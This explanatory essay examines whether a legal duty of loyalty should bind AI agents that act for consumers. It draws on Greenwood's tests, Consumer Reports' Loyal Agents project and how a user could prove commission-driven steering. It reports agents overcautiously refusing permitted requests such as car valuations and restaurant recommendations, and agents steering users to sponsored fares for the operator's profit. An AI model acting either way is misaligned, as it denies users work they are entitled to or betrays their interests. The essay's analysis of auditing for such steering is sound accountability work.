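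In all seven failures, the agent refused work it was allowed to do. It told a user who asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth that valuations were outside its authority, and it wouldn't recommend a restaurant. It also refused to produce a credit report on a named man, which Greenwood counts as a failure but many people would call prudent. A law could encourage the same behaviour, because a company is much less likely to be sued for refusing a task than for doing it badly. Ruth's agent, for example, could avoid steering her by refusing to book anything.

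These tests measure loyalty when the model has little reason to be disloyal. Wu and colleagues' flight experiment included instructions to favour a sponsor, but here the only standing instructions were to be loyal. The tests suggest that an operator that wants a cautious agent can largely get one by writing down its duties. They don't show whether operators will do that, or what happens when a commission gives them a reason not to. Greenwood acknowledges that the requests are not typical of real use and that he didn't test a finished agent with tools and memory.

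### Agents from a consumer organisation

Stanford's Loyal Agents project, a collaboration with Consumer Reports, commissioned Greenwood's work, and he is a member of its team. According to *Loyal Agents*, the project plans an open, neutral service that would rate agents on performance and on how well they meet duties such as care and loyalty. Language models would do some of the judging, which could be a weakness. When Maier and colleagues had three models grade the same flight recommendations, the models disagreed widely about how many hid a sponsorship.

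Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* lists Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa among the organisations at the project's second workshop. One of its three research questions is what legal duties agents should owe their users. Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed that question, but neither had accepted such a duty in its consumer terms at the time of Greenwood's survey.

The project also plans agents of its own. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* follows a customer who replaces a dishwasher, complains about it and returns it. Development would start with product research, where Consumer Reports can use its own ratings and needs no cooperation from sellers. Purchases and returns would come later because they involve payments and outside companies. The first versions would cover "happy paths", where each task goes as intended, and would leave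 out negotiation. This is a reasonable way to build software, but it postpones the situations in which someone could profit from an agent's disloyalty.

Consumer Reports has already run a simpler agent on a large scale. Its Permission Slip app, launched in 2022, asked companies to delete people's data or stop selling it. California's privacy law lets a consumer appoint an "authorized agent" to make such requests. Users verified their email address and phone number and signed an agreement that let the organisation act for them, according to Consumer Reports' *How does Permission Slip work?* Members fund Consumer Reports, so it had no obvious reason to be lenient with a company that sold their data.

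The app processed nearly 5 million requests, according to Consumer Reports' *Permission Slip's Next Chapter with DeleteMe*. This is good evidence that people will delegate a tedious task to an organisation they trust, though one person could send many requests. The total doesn't show whether companies complied, since it would be the same if they had ignored every request. The app's record is also about control of data rather than loyalty, because the app made few choices for its users and so had few chances to steer them.

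In 2026 Consumer Reports handed its Permission Slip app to DeleteMe, which specialises in removing personal data, and expected DeleteMe to be in full control by July. Anyone who chose the app because Consumer Reports ran it now depends on another organisation with its own finances, though users may notice no difference. A legal duty of loyalty would bind whoever operated the agent. But even Consumer Reports has not accepted such a duty in general. Greenwood notes that its user agreement says it creates no "fiduciary" relationship with users.

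### How would Ruth prove a breach?

Suppose Congress created a duty of loyalty that covered booking flights, and Ruth's agent bought the $790 ticket so that the operator collected its $40. To win a lawsuit, Ruth would have to prove several things, and the operator would have most of the evidence.

| What Ruth has to show | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What she asked for | Her request and her standing rule about the cheapest fare | Ruth, if she saved dated copies |
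| The agent could have bought the $640 ticket | The search results at the time of booking | The operator and the search tool |
| The operator gained from the other ticket | The commission agreement and the payment | The operator and the airline |
| The commission affected the choice | The operator's instructions, and tests with the commission removed | The operator, or an auditor who runs the tests |

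The access log in an ordinary personal data store would contain none of the evidence in the last three rows. Ruth's store could hold a much more useful record if the agent had to save the full search results there before paying. Fares change within hours, so she probably couldn't reconstruct the results later. The search tool could digitally sign the results, which would reveal any later change by Ruth or the operator.

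The operator might object to giving Ruth its instructions, because competitors could copy them. It could instead give her a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text that changes whenever the text does. She couldn't read the instructions from the code, but if a court later ordered the operator to produce them, she could check that they were the version her agent used.

With the search results and her dated rule, Ruth could show that the agent had passed over a cheaper ticket that met her requirements, but this might have been a mistake. Under the rebuttable presumption, the law could presume disloyalty whenever an agent rejects a cheaper matching option in favour of one that pays its operator, and the operator would then have to prove that it had an innocent reason. Ruth would know when to check because the operator would have to disclose its commissions.

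If the search tool had left out the $640 fare, the log would show only that the agent picked the best option it was given. Ruth would need prices recorded at the same time from another source to discover the omission. An operator that writes the log itself could also leave things out. Software on Ruth's computer could record what the agent received more reliably, but only if the agent ran there.

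An auditor could detect much of this steering without any user's records, by sending an agent the same request with and without a commission. Suppose an honest agent would always choose the cheaper ticket. If an agent chose the sponsor's ticket half the time, as GPT-5.1 did in Wu and colleagues' test, an audit of five requests would have a 97% chance of catching it. If it steered only 2% of the time, the auditor would need about 172 requests for the same chance. A regulator could easily send that many, though Ruth could not.

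User-held logs could reveal steering that audits miss. An operator might steer only customers with long purchase histories and high incomes, which an auditor's new test accounts would lack. Real customers' logs would show the pattern if enough people shared them with a cooperative or the FTC. A law could require operators to deliver the logs in a standard format so that users wouldn't each have to work out what to save.

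These logs would be sensitive because they would reveal where Ruth goes and what she can afford. If the operator kept them, the company under suspicion would control the evidence and have another detailed record of her life. Ruth could instead keep them herself and let an auditor read only the log of a single booking. If she sued the operator, though, it could ask the court for access to more of her records.

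Ruth might also have to prove that an agent made the purchase. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that agents now use their users' login details, so the airline's records would show only that Ruth bought a ticket. They want each agent to carry a short-lived credential that names the user, the responsible company and the limits of the agent's authority. Ruth would then know whom to sue, but she would still need the logs or an audit to find out why the agent made its choice.

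### Does a duty replace control of data?

Control of data works better than a duty of loyalty when the harm is disclosure. If Ruth's store never releases her medical notes, no operator can misuse them, while a court can't make an airline forget a diagnosis it has already seen. Prevention also spares her from having to discover a breach.

A legal duty of loyalty does more to prevent steering than control of data does, because the duty applies to the operator's instructions and commissions. Regulators could enforce it through audits even if nobody used a personal data store. Even a perfect store would not stop the operator from taking the $40.

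A duty of loyalty and user-held data work better together, mainly because each makes up for a practical weakness in the other. User-held records would make a breach easier to prove, and portable memory would let Ruth leave a disloyal operator without starting again. The duty would give her a legal claim that those records could support. Under the terms that Greenwood surveyed, a log showing that her agent had ignored the $640 ticket would give Ruth good reason to complain, but the company never promised to choose that ticket.
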